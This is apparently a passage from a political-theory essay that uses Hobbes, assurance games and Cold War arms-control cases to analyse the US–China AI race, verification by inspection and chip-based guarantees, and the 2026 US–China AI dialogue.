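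These results are poor evidence of how frightened people behave, because the models learned from human writing, including books on nuclear strategy, and had nothing to lose. They matter more as a warning about using such systems for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but a model could still help write the recommendations a leader receives. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question five times, it sometimes gave a nuclear recommendation and sometimes a non-nuclear one for about a quarter of the questions.

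## What can give each side assurance

Most governments that feared their neighbours did not strike first, but caution alone leaves both sides armed and afraid. To stop being at war in Hobbes's sense, each side needs assurance that the other will not attack. Hobbes thought only a common power could provide it. Later writers asked whether two armed parties could reassure each other without one.

### Covenants and the sword

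Suppose A and B agree to melt down their swords, A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Hobbes called this a covenant, an agreement in which one party must trust the other to do his part later. On Monday night only B has a sword. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". A has only B's word, which is too weak to restrain B's ambition, greed or anger. A can foresee this, so he keeps his sword, and the agreement fails even if B was honest. Melting both swords at the same time would help only for a while, because either man could forge another.

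Hobbes considered what else might hold people to their promises. Some take pride in keeping their word, but he thought them too rare to rely on. Others fear the person they would wrong, but without a government nobody knows who is stronger until they fight. Two people without a government can only make each other swear by the God they fear, and Hobbes thought an oath added nothing to their obligation to keep the promise.

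Hobbes gives his remedy in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*. Each person agrees with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, which can then use their combined strength to punish anyone who breaks a covenant. The punishment must outweigh what the offender hopes to gain. If B would gain 30 by keeping his sword, and officers catch half of those who cheat, the punishment must be a loss of more than 60.

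The threat of punishing B also changes what A does. In the assurance game set out earlier, A waits if the chance that B will strike is below one half. If the officers reduce that chance from 60% to 40%, A no longer has reason to strike first, and so B has less to fear from A. A government can therefore bring peace even if it cannot prevent every attack.

It is hard to explain how such a government could begin, because if covenants are worthless without a power to enforce them, so is the covenant that creates the power. Hobbes could answer that once enough people obey the sovereign, he can punish the rest. But each person would first want to know that enough others would obey, which is the assurance problem again. Conquest avoids the difficulty, since the conqueror can already enforce his commands, and Hobbes accepted it as another way to found a state.

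Hobbes's remedy gives neighbours assurance about each other, but much less about their ruler, who may also be dangerous. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes denied that subjects could hold the sovereign to a covenant, because there would be no judge between them. Locke objected in the *Second Treatise* that people would be foolish to escape polecats and foxes only to let lions devour them.

### The reply to the Foole

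In chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole, who asks why he should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes's reply concerns someone whose partner has already done his part, such as B deciding whether to melt his sword after A has melted his own, or someone who lives under a power that can compel him. Hobbes does not defend keeping promises where neither side has done its part and nobody can enforce them.

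Hobbes thinks B should keep his word, because a known cheat loses the allies he needs to survive. B might escape discovery, but Hobbes argues that cheating would still be unreasonable because it would have succeeded only by luck.

Suppose B would gain 20 by cheating and lose 200 if his allies found out. Cheating then benefits him, on average, if the chance of discovery is below 10%. A clever Foole would cheat only when he felt sure of getting away with it. Hobbes's best answer is that people judge their chances poorly, and that B has too much to lose to trust his own estimate. This is sensible advice, though it doesn't prove that cheating is always unwise.

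The reply also creates a problem for Hobbes. If a reasonable B would do his part once A had done his, A seems to have good reason to go first. Hobbes must answer that A can't tell whether B will follow his reason or his greed. A may therefore have too little reason to trust B, even if B has good reason to be trustworthy.

### Why Hobbes proposed no sovereign over states

Hobbes's argument seems to imply that states, too, should submit to a common power, but he never proposed one. He thought subjects could live tolerably under kings who armed against each other. According to The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said*, he expected states to deal peacefully with one another by making treaties and following the laws of nature.

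Hobbes's laws of nature are rules that reason recommends to anyone who wants to stay alive. They include giving mediators safe conduct, submitting disputes to an arbitrator and never judging one's own case. Chapter 30 of *Of Common-Wealth* applies them to rulers, but only in conscience. Hobbes explains in chapter 15 that the laws always oblige people to want peace, but to act accordingly only where it is safe.

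Treaties have the same weakness. In chapter 22 of *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes calls leagues between states "profitable for the time they last" and says that they bind only until a just cause of distrust arises. In chapter 14, he limits this excuse to new causes, so a ruler who signs a treaty with a rival he already distrusts cannot later cite the same distrust as his reason for breaking it. But each ruler decides for himself whether this limit applies.

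States sometimes keep such agreements. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards. Britain paid, although nobody could have forced it to. But an agreement to give up weapons is harder to keep. The sum Britain paid was small compared with the cost of a war, and paying it did not make Britain easier to invade, as disarming would.

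Some scholars think Hobbes expected peace abroad to follow from good government at home. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* attributes to him the view that a state able to keep order within its borders would seldom attack others. Hanson (1984), in *Thomas Hobbes's “highway to peace”*, suggests that Hobbes meant his reforms of politics and education to improve relations between states. This would explain why he saw no need for a world sovereign. But chapter 17 describes kingdoms, which already have governments, attacking their neighbours "upon all pretences of danger, and fear of invasion".

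Baliga and Sjöström describe a model in which good government helps only if the neighbours also seem peaceful. Leaders who need the support of the typical citizen lose office if they attack a peaceful neighbour or hold back against an aggressive one. The most warlike leaders are those who can stay in office after an unnecessary attack but not after appearing weak. Citizens who fear a neighbour may therefore push their government towards war, however well it keeps order at home.

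### When talk is enough

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can work as a remedy if people differ in how much they want to know what the other side will do. This holds even though an honest neighbour and a treacherous one would both promise to wait.

In their model, each side says either "Dove" or "Hawk" before it acts. Peaceable sides say "Dove". So do very tough ones, who plan to strike and want their victim to stay passive. Between them are fairly tough sides, who would keep the peace with a peaceful opponent but are quick to strike if in doubt. They say "Hawk", which makes conflict more likely but tells them what to expect:

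| What the two sides say | What they do |
|---|---|
| Both say "Hawk" | Neither strikes |
| One says "Hawk", the other "Dove" | Both strike |
| Both say "Dove" | Peaceable sides wait, very tough sides strike |

Two hawkish messages lead to peace because saying "Hawk" is evidence that the speaker would accept peace. A side that was determined to strike would have said "Dove".

In the earlier example, a victim loses 1.05, the costs of striking are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only one person in a thousand would attack a passive opponent. Everybody strikes if they cannot talk to each other. When they can, Baliga and Sjöström's equations have a solution in which 11.5% of people are very tough, 0.8% are fairly tough and the rest are peaceable. Two strangers then keep the peace about 77% of the time.

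The tiny group of fairly tough people stops the fear from spreading. After two dovish messages, the chance of attack is about 11.6%, enough to make anyone with a cost below about 0.123 strike. The very tough, whose costs are below 0.115, will strike anyway. People with costs between 0.115 and 0.123 would be the next to strike out of fear, but they have already said "Hawk", so no one else is frightened into attacking.

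Even so, in about one pair in five, a very tough side says "Dove" and then strikes a peaceable one. The solution also disappears if more than about 11% of people would attack a passive opponent. Talk also fails if the first-strike advantage is so large that most people would rather attack than keep the peace, or if the danger comes from false alarms rather than doubts about motives. Frightened governments also seem unlikely to settle on such a strange code without help.

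Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of these strategies. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany pause their shipbuilding for a year, but Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's, and later broke the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union both seem to have been sincere when they signed a 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. These cases show that dovish words can be honest or dishonest, but British ministers in 1935 needed to know whether Hitler's were honest.

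Hostile words may be easier to believe than friendly ones. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a state that feels threatened may arm, find new allies or strike first. A government therefore has good reason not to make a threat it doesn't mean, whereas a false promise of friendship doesn't carry that risk.

Outsiders can also use words to start a conflict. In another model, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who wants his own country to attack. His provocation works even though everyone knows what he wants, because each side expects the other to react and neither can safely be the only one to ignore him. Their example is the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon, whose visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000 helped set off a Palestinian uprising.

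### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw his missiles, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed messages rather than voices so that neither side would misunderstand a hurried translation.

The hotline proved useful during the war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Israel said the attack was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to help it. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

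A hotline can help a government explain something its rival can check, such as the course of a few aircraft. It is much less useful against the fear of a surprise attack. If Soviet radars had shown American missiles on their way, Johnson would have denied launching them whether or not he had, so a quick denial over the hotline would have given the Soviets no new reason to believe him.

### Concessions that an aggressor would not make

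Deeds can be more convincing than words if they require a sacrifice. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a security seeker can prove its good intentions through a costly signal, a concession that an aggressor would not be willing to make.

Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a security seeker, who hopes for a long peace, and 6 to an aggressor, who expects to fight before long anyway. What a rival learns from a concession depends on its cost:

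| Cost of the concession | Security seeker's gain | Aggressor's gain | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | Nothing, since both would make it |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | Whoever makes it is a security seeker |
| 12 | −2 | −6 | Nothing, since neither would make it |

Only a concession worth between 6 and 10 to the side making it distinguishes a peaceful side from an aggressor. Small gestures often fail because a rival can dismiss them as something an aggressor would also do.

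In practice the rival would have to guess these numbers. Suppose it thinks that half of all governments are aggressors, and that one aggressor in ten values being trusted enough to accept a loss of 8. After seeing the concession, it should still put the chance of facing an aggressor at about 9%. An aggressor might even value trust more than a security seeker does, because a trusting victim is easier to surprise. A good signal is therefore a concession that would harm an aggressor's interests more than a security seeker's, such as giving up the weapons most useful for attack.

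### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev made several large concessions in the late 1980s. In 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988. That December he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and remove six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

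Kydd argues that these were costly signals and that they worked. The tank divisions are the clearest example, because a Soviet government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed them. Gorbachev could safely give them up because his second-strike force still protected the Soviet Union from attack.

Western leaders changed their minds at different times. Reagan, visiting Moscow in May 1988, said his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. But in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new president's national security adviser, said the Cold War was not over and suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western allies. The fall of the Eastern European governments later that year was much harder to explain as a trick. This sequence supports Kydd, since the largest concession won over people whom smaller ones had not. Reagan's case fits less well, because he was reassured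 before the largest concessions, after several long meetings with Gorbachev, so talk may have mattered too.

Another objection is that Gorbachev had little choice. The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline forced the Soviet Union to retreat. If cutting the army saved money that Gorbachev badly needed, the cuts were less costly than they looked. In the example above, a saving of 3 would reduce the cost of the concession from 8 to 5. An aggressor would then make the concession too, so the rival would learn only that the Soviet Union was poor.

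Poverty explains the troop cuts better than it explains the loss of Eastern Europe, which an aggressor who was only resting would have tried to keep. Even a completely convincing signal would have reassured the West only about Gorbachev. In April 1989 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, predicted that Gorbachev would fail and be replaced by someone more hostile. But that successor would at least have needed years to rebuild the tanks that the army had scrapped.

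### What inspectors see and attackers can use

Inspection can give assurance without requiring either side to believe the other's account of its motives. If B's inspectors can see that A has no missiles, A's character matters less. But the information A reveals to prove its restraint may also help B attack.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms control agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that it endangers the side being inspected. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and they think this is the main reason why arms control is rare.

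Suppose A has agreed to keep no more than 50 missiles and moves them among 500 shelters. B has 100 warheads, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If B doesn't know which shelters hold missiles, it can aim one warhead at each of 100 shelters and expect to destroy eight missiles. If inspectors have told B where the missiles are, it can aim two warheads at each and expect to destroy 48.

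B needs to know how many missiles A has but not where they are. Inspectors could open 50 shelters chosen at random, and A could then move its missiles again. The inspectors would find about five missiles if A was honest and about ten if it had secretly doubled its force. Under President Jimmy Carter, the United States planned something similar, with 200 missiles moving among 4,600 shelters whose roofs would open for Soviet satellites. Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. A country whose safety depends on hiding a factory or its leader's whereabouts cannot use this method so easily.

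Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, while Saddam Hussein tried to keep them away from the security services that protected him. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. Saddam had a sound reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no banned weapons left to hide, but obstructing them made it look as though he still had some.

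Baliga and Sjöström found that inspection can also be dangerous for a country facing two kinds of enemy. Suppose a greedy enemy will attack if it puts the chance that the country has weapons of mass destruction below 30%, and a fearful one will attack if it puts the chance above 60%. If both put it at 40%, neither attacks. But the fearful enemy will attack if an inspection finds the weapons, and the greedy one will attack if it finds none. The country is therefore safest if it keeps both guessing, though only while their estimates stay between 30% and 60%. Uncertainty did not protect Iraq in 2003, when the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

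### Inspections under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because finding even one missile proves a violation. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, visited sites that each side had declared at short notice, and monitored one missile factory in each country from outside for 13 years.

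The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile with a first stage much like that of a banned one. American inspectors X-rayed the containers leaving the plant. The two governments had to agree on how much of each missile the X-rays could show, so that the Americans could rule out a banned missile without learning too much about the permitted one. Even so, the X-ray machine caused a dispute in 1990.

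American negotiators at first demanded the right to inspect any site at any time. When the Soviet Union showed it would accept very intrusive inspections, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors visiting secret American sites and private companies, and they dropped the demand. This is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, since the side that had pressed hardest for openness also had secrets to protect.

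The inspections gave both governments strong assurance that the declared missiles were gone. They gave much less assurance about undeclared sites, and none about missiles on submarines and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. They also could not show what either government would build later. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew.

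## Governments racing to build advanced AI

The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and each has reason to worry about what the other would do with a large lead. The greatest worry is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the countries that had it would "wield complete dominance" over those that didn't. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a crash programme, like the one that built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

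Two governments are in a security dilemma if both would rather not build superintelligence, but each hurries to build it because it fears the other will. The situation is different if one of them wants to dominate the world, or if neither is really trying to build superintelligence.

### What a decisive advantage would require

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. First, the AI would have to improve very fast, because otherwise rivals could catch up or interfere. Second, it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since even a much weaker country is hard to coerce if it can still destroy its enemy's cities.

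In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that some writers think AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design missile defences that let nothing through. James Fearon, who explained why a large first-strike advantage can rule out bargains, is doubtful. In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argued that states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

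The standard of success would also be very high. Suppose AI gave one side a 95% chance of finding and sinking each of its rival's ten missile submarines. The chance of sinking all ten would be only about 60%, and a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. Kennedy was unwilling to take that sort of risk during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962.

However, governments may act on the belief even if it is false. A government that thinks its deterrent may stop working in five years has a motive for a preventive attack, and its rival may notice this and become nervous too. Rendall and colleagues add that unfounded worries about a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

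### Why AI is hard to count and to classify

Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is mild when defence is easier than attack and when governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, but neither condition clearly holds for AI.

The owner of a program that finds flaws in software can use it to repair their own computers or to break into someone else's. A rival who learns that the program exists can't tell which use the owner intends, and the owner may not have decided. Whether such programs help attackers more than defenders depends partly on how quickly people install repairs, which may change from year to year.

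Governments would also find it hard to judge who was ahead. Satellites can photograph missile silos and data centres, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train AI. But two data centres with the same chips may produce systems of very different ability, because much depends on the researchers' methods. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and both might go into a war expecting to win. One of them might also be unaware of hackers in its military networks.

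The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that arms control works best for technologies whose military uses are easy to distinguish from civilian ones and which are not integrated into the rest of the economy. Most AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on what it produced.

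They are probably right that such a project would be hard to hide, at least for now. But its purpose would be harder to establish, because a company could train an ordinary commercial model and a much more dangerous successor in the same building, on the same chips. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better methods, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

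### Why racing may be self-defeating

Supporters of racing often say that if we don't build advanced AI, someone worse will. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) observes that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Katzke and Futerman reply that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, a rival who expects this has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The advantage also depends on very rapid improvement, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. A system strong enough to defeat any army would also be the worst kind to lose control of. If the owners did control it, they could use it against their fellow citizens, so an American victory might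 end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game. With their payoffs, and the American payoff first, it looks like this:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, as the American government sees it, that China will race. Holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Racing is better only when *p* is above eight ninths, or about 89%. Even a deeply suspicious government should therefore hold back, and inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

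But this threshold depends on the payoffs, and another example in the same paper implies a much lower one. Suppose the United States is about to complete a superintelligence and estimates a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which the American government considers as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk. On these assumptions, it should race whenever it thinks the chance that China will build one instead is above 10%.

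The two thresholds differ because, in the table, being beaten is only slightly worse than racing. If being beaten were worth −71 instead of 0, the threshold in the table would also be 10%. Inspections would then have to be quite good. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that China would cheat on an agreement. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats and find nothing, the chance that China is cheating falls to about 8%, just below the threshold. If they catch only half and find nothing, it falls to about 18%, and the United States would race.

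Katzke and Futerman also assume that both governments care mainly about survival. A government that wanted to dominate others and was confident it could control its AI might prefer winning the race to mutual restraint. Their argument works best against people who favour racing purely for safety, which is the reason most public advocates of racing give.

### The suicide region

Governments should be more cautious when the potential disaster is worse. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached that conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a model in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

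Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster makes no difference. In the simplest version of Tan's model, the winner takes a prize worth *V* and the loser gets nothing. Building the AI costs *I*. It stays under control with chance *π*, and if it doesn't, both sides suffer a loss of *D*. The two choices are then worth:

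deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a government compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 80%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. A government will race for any prize above 12.5, but it gains on average from deploying only if the prize is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the suicide region. With a prize of 30, a government expects to lose 6 if it deploys first and 20 if its rival does, so it deploys first. If *D* rises to 1,000, the suicide region runs from 12.5 to 262.5.

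Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. A government that doesn't attack can expect to stay at peace, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against attacking. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 37.5 if the harm from war is 100, or above 262.5 if it is 1,000. Mutual destruction deters an attacker because a government can avoid it by waiting, but waiting offers no such protection in Tan's race.

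This conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy a system that is just as dangerous. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if one's own side waits. Waiting then carries an expected loss of only *r*(1 − *π*)*D*, and the smallest prize worth racing for changes as follows:

| Chance that the rival deploys, *r* | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
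| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the top one. Even when *r* is 90%, a disaster ten times as large more than doubles the prize needed to justify racing. With a prize of 30, a government should race if it puts *r* above 30% for a disaster of size 100, but only above 93% for one of size 1,000.

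Tan's suicide region is an assurance game if we drop the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy advanced AI. Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes a race that has already begun. But a rival that is racing may still be years from success, or may stop if it sees a chance of agreement. The assumption leaves out the possibility that assurance could work.

The formula understates the pressure to race in one respect, because it sets the value of defeat at zero. Tan describes defeat as a loss of sovereignty, which most governments would regard as a disaster in itself, and dread of that outcome gives a government more reason to hurry.

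The prospect of a worse disaster can even encourage a government to race if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it gives itself an 80% chance of keeping control and its rival only 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the expected loss. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, letting the rival go first adds 100. Each government can easily believe that it is the more careful one. Hobbes noticed that almost everyone thinks himself wiser than his neighbours, and people may judge their own caution in the same way.

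Tan suggests requiring the winner to give the loser half the prize, so that neither would gain by deploying first. But a winner with a decisive advantage could keep everything, because nobody would be strong enough to stop it. Hobbes found the same weakness in covenants, since the loser would have to perform first and trust the winner to perform later. Tan also proposes that whoever deploys a system should forfeit a large deposit unless independent experts have certified it as safe. That might restrain a company, but it is hard to see who would hold the deposits of two great powers.

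In Tan's model, inspections would help while both sides were far from finishing, because each could see that it had time. Near the end, inspections might make things worse, because a government that learned its rival was about to succeed could rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### The case for racing

The strongest reason to race is that China may build superintelligence even if the United States holds back, in which case American restraint would only give China the lead. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because rulers who could watch and manipulate everybody would be very hard to overthrow. This argument for racing follows what Jervis called the deterrence model, in which concessions to an ambitious rival invite more trouble.

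Aschenbrenner also thought that racing could make AI safer. A country with "a healthy lead" could slow down near the end to work on safety, which a lead of only a month would not allow. The larger lead would also let it negotiate international rules from a position of strength. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more immediate reason to stay ahead, saying that American companies' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

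Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would work as Aschenbrenner hoped. China might attack before the United States could use its lead. An American government might also prefer to keep the lead rather than give it up for the sake of safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would share human aims. An American monopoly also would not protect Americans from a dictator of their own.

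Katzke and Futerman add that China has the least reason to attack if it thinks it can still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no extra time for safety. A long lead over China would leave enough time but give China the most reason to interfere. Spies could also shorten the lead, since stealing a copy of a finished system would save a rival most of the work.

These are good reasons to doubt that a lead guarantees safety, but falling behind could still be dangerous. Someone who thinks China is very likely to race, and that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, can accept these reasons and still prefer to race. The disagreement is mostly about how likely China is to hold back and how well anyone could check that it was doing so.

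Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest a policy that depends less on the answer. They would have the United States make itself harder to hurt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI, rather than try to win the race or slow progress. This resembles building a wall instead of attacking the neighbour. The policy is attractive if AI improves gradually, but less so if a superintelligence could soon get past any defence.

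### Whether there is a race at all

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them believe it, while others may find it useful, since a company helping to beat China can ask for public money and light regulation.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, finding it far from clear that the United States and China are racing. They say that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They also noted that neither country had imposed the secrecy that surrounded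 the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has not been consistent either. It has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia to sell China a powerful chip, the H200, under certain conditions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, so China may want to race but lack the means. A government that is behind also has good reason to play down its ambitions and call for cooperation, whatever it plans to do after catching up.

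Some of the disagreement comes from using "race" in two senses. The United States and China are competing to build better AI and sell it to the world, but this does not mean that either government has decided to build superintelligence before the other can. Competing for customers gives neither side a reason to fear for its survival, although it may bring both closer to building systems that would give them one.

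If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, talk of a race is still dangerous, because Chinese leaders who hear that America is racing for dominance may decide they must race too. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers ready. The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built a large force of its own.

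### The dialogue and the incident channel

Chinese officials said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had just held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

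After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American government called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue, but the terms mean the same thing here because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The next exchange was to take place by November according to the American announcement, and in November according to the Chinese one.

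Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's AI breaks into a Chinese power station by mistake. A quick message could explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the intrusion. As with the Cold War hotline, the message would be convincing only if the other side could check it, for instance against records the sender supplied. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency, which would at least let officials learn whose explanations had proved reliable.

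Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could make both countries safer without either having to trust the other's intentions, because neither gains if its rival loses control of an AI. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

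Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an observer can see a missile launch but not whether a person or a program chose the target.

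Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor Xinhua's account mentions a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. So far the two governments have announced ways to talk and one general principle, but no limit on how capable an AI either may build. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke in Shenzhen against global rules that he said could constrain AI.

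Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne reports that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy, but that Chinese buyers had ordered few while China tried to develop its own. American officials see the controls as protection against a dangerous rival, but Chinese officials can easily see them as an attempt to keep China weak, and so as a reason to stop depending on American chips. If China succeeds, the United States will lose some of its power to slow Chinese AI and perhaps some of its ability to see how much computing power China has.

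### Guarantees built into chips

Chips could also provide assurance. Katzke and Futerman list controls built into chips among the ways to check an agreement, along with satellites, outside auditors and whistleblowers. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the AI model it was training. The chips' owner would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched this record.

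If a government secretly used a tenth of its chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who examined 50 chips at random would miss it only about one time in 200. If it used one chip in a hundred, they would miss it about 60% of the time. They would then need a larger sample, or a rule that covered only projects too big to run on so few chips. The method works only for chips that inspectors know about, so they would also need a register that tracked chips from the factory onwards.

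In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues went further and proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A secure processor attached to each AI chip would check every large job against rules both governments had accepted and block any that broke them. This could enforce an agreement without a common power above the two governments, though Hobbes thought such enforcement impossible. It could also reveal less than an ordinary inspection, because the processor could confirm that a job complied without disclosing its purpose.

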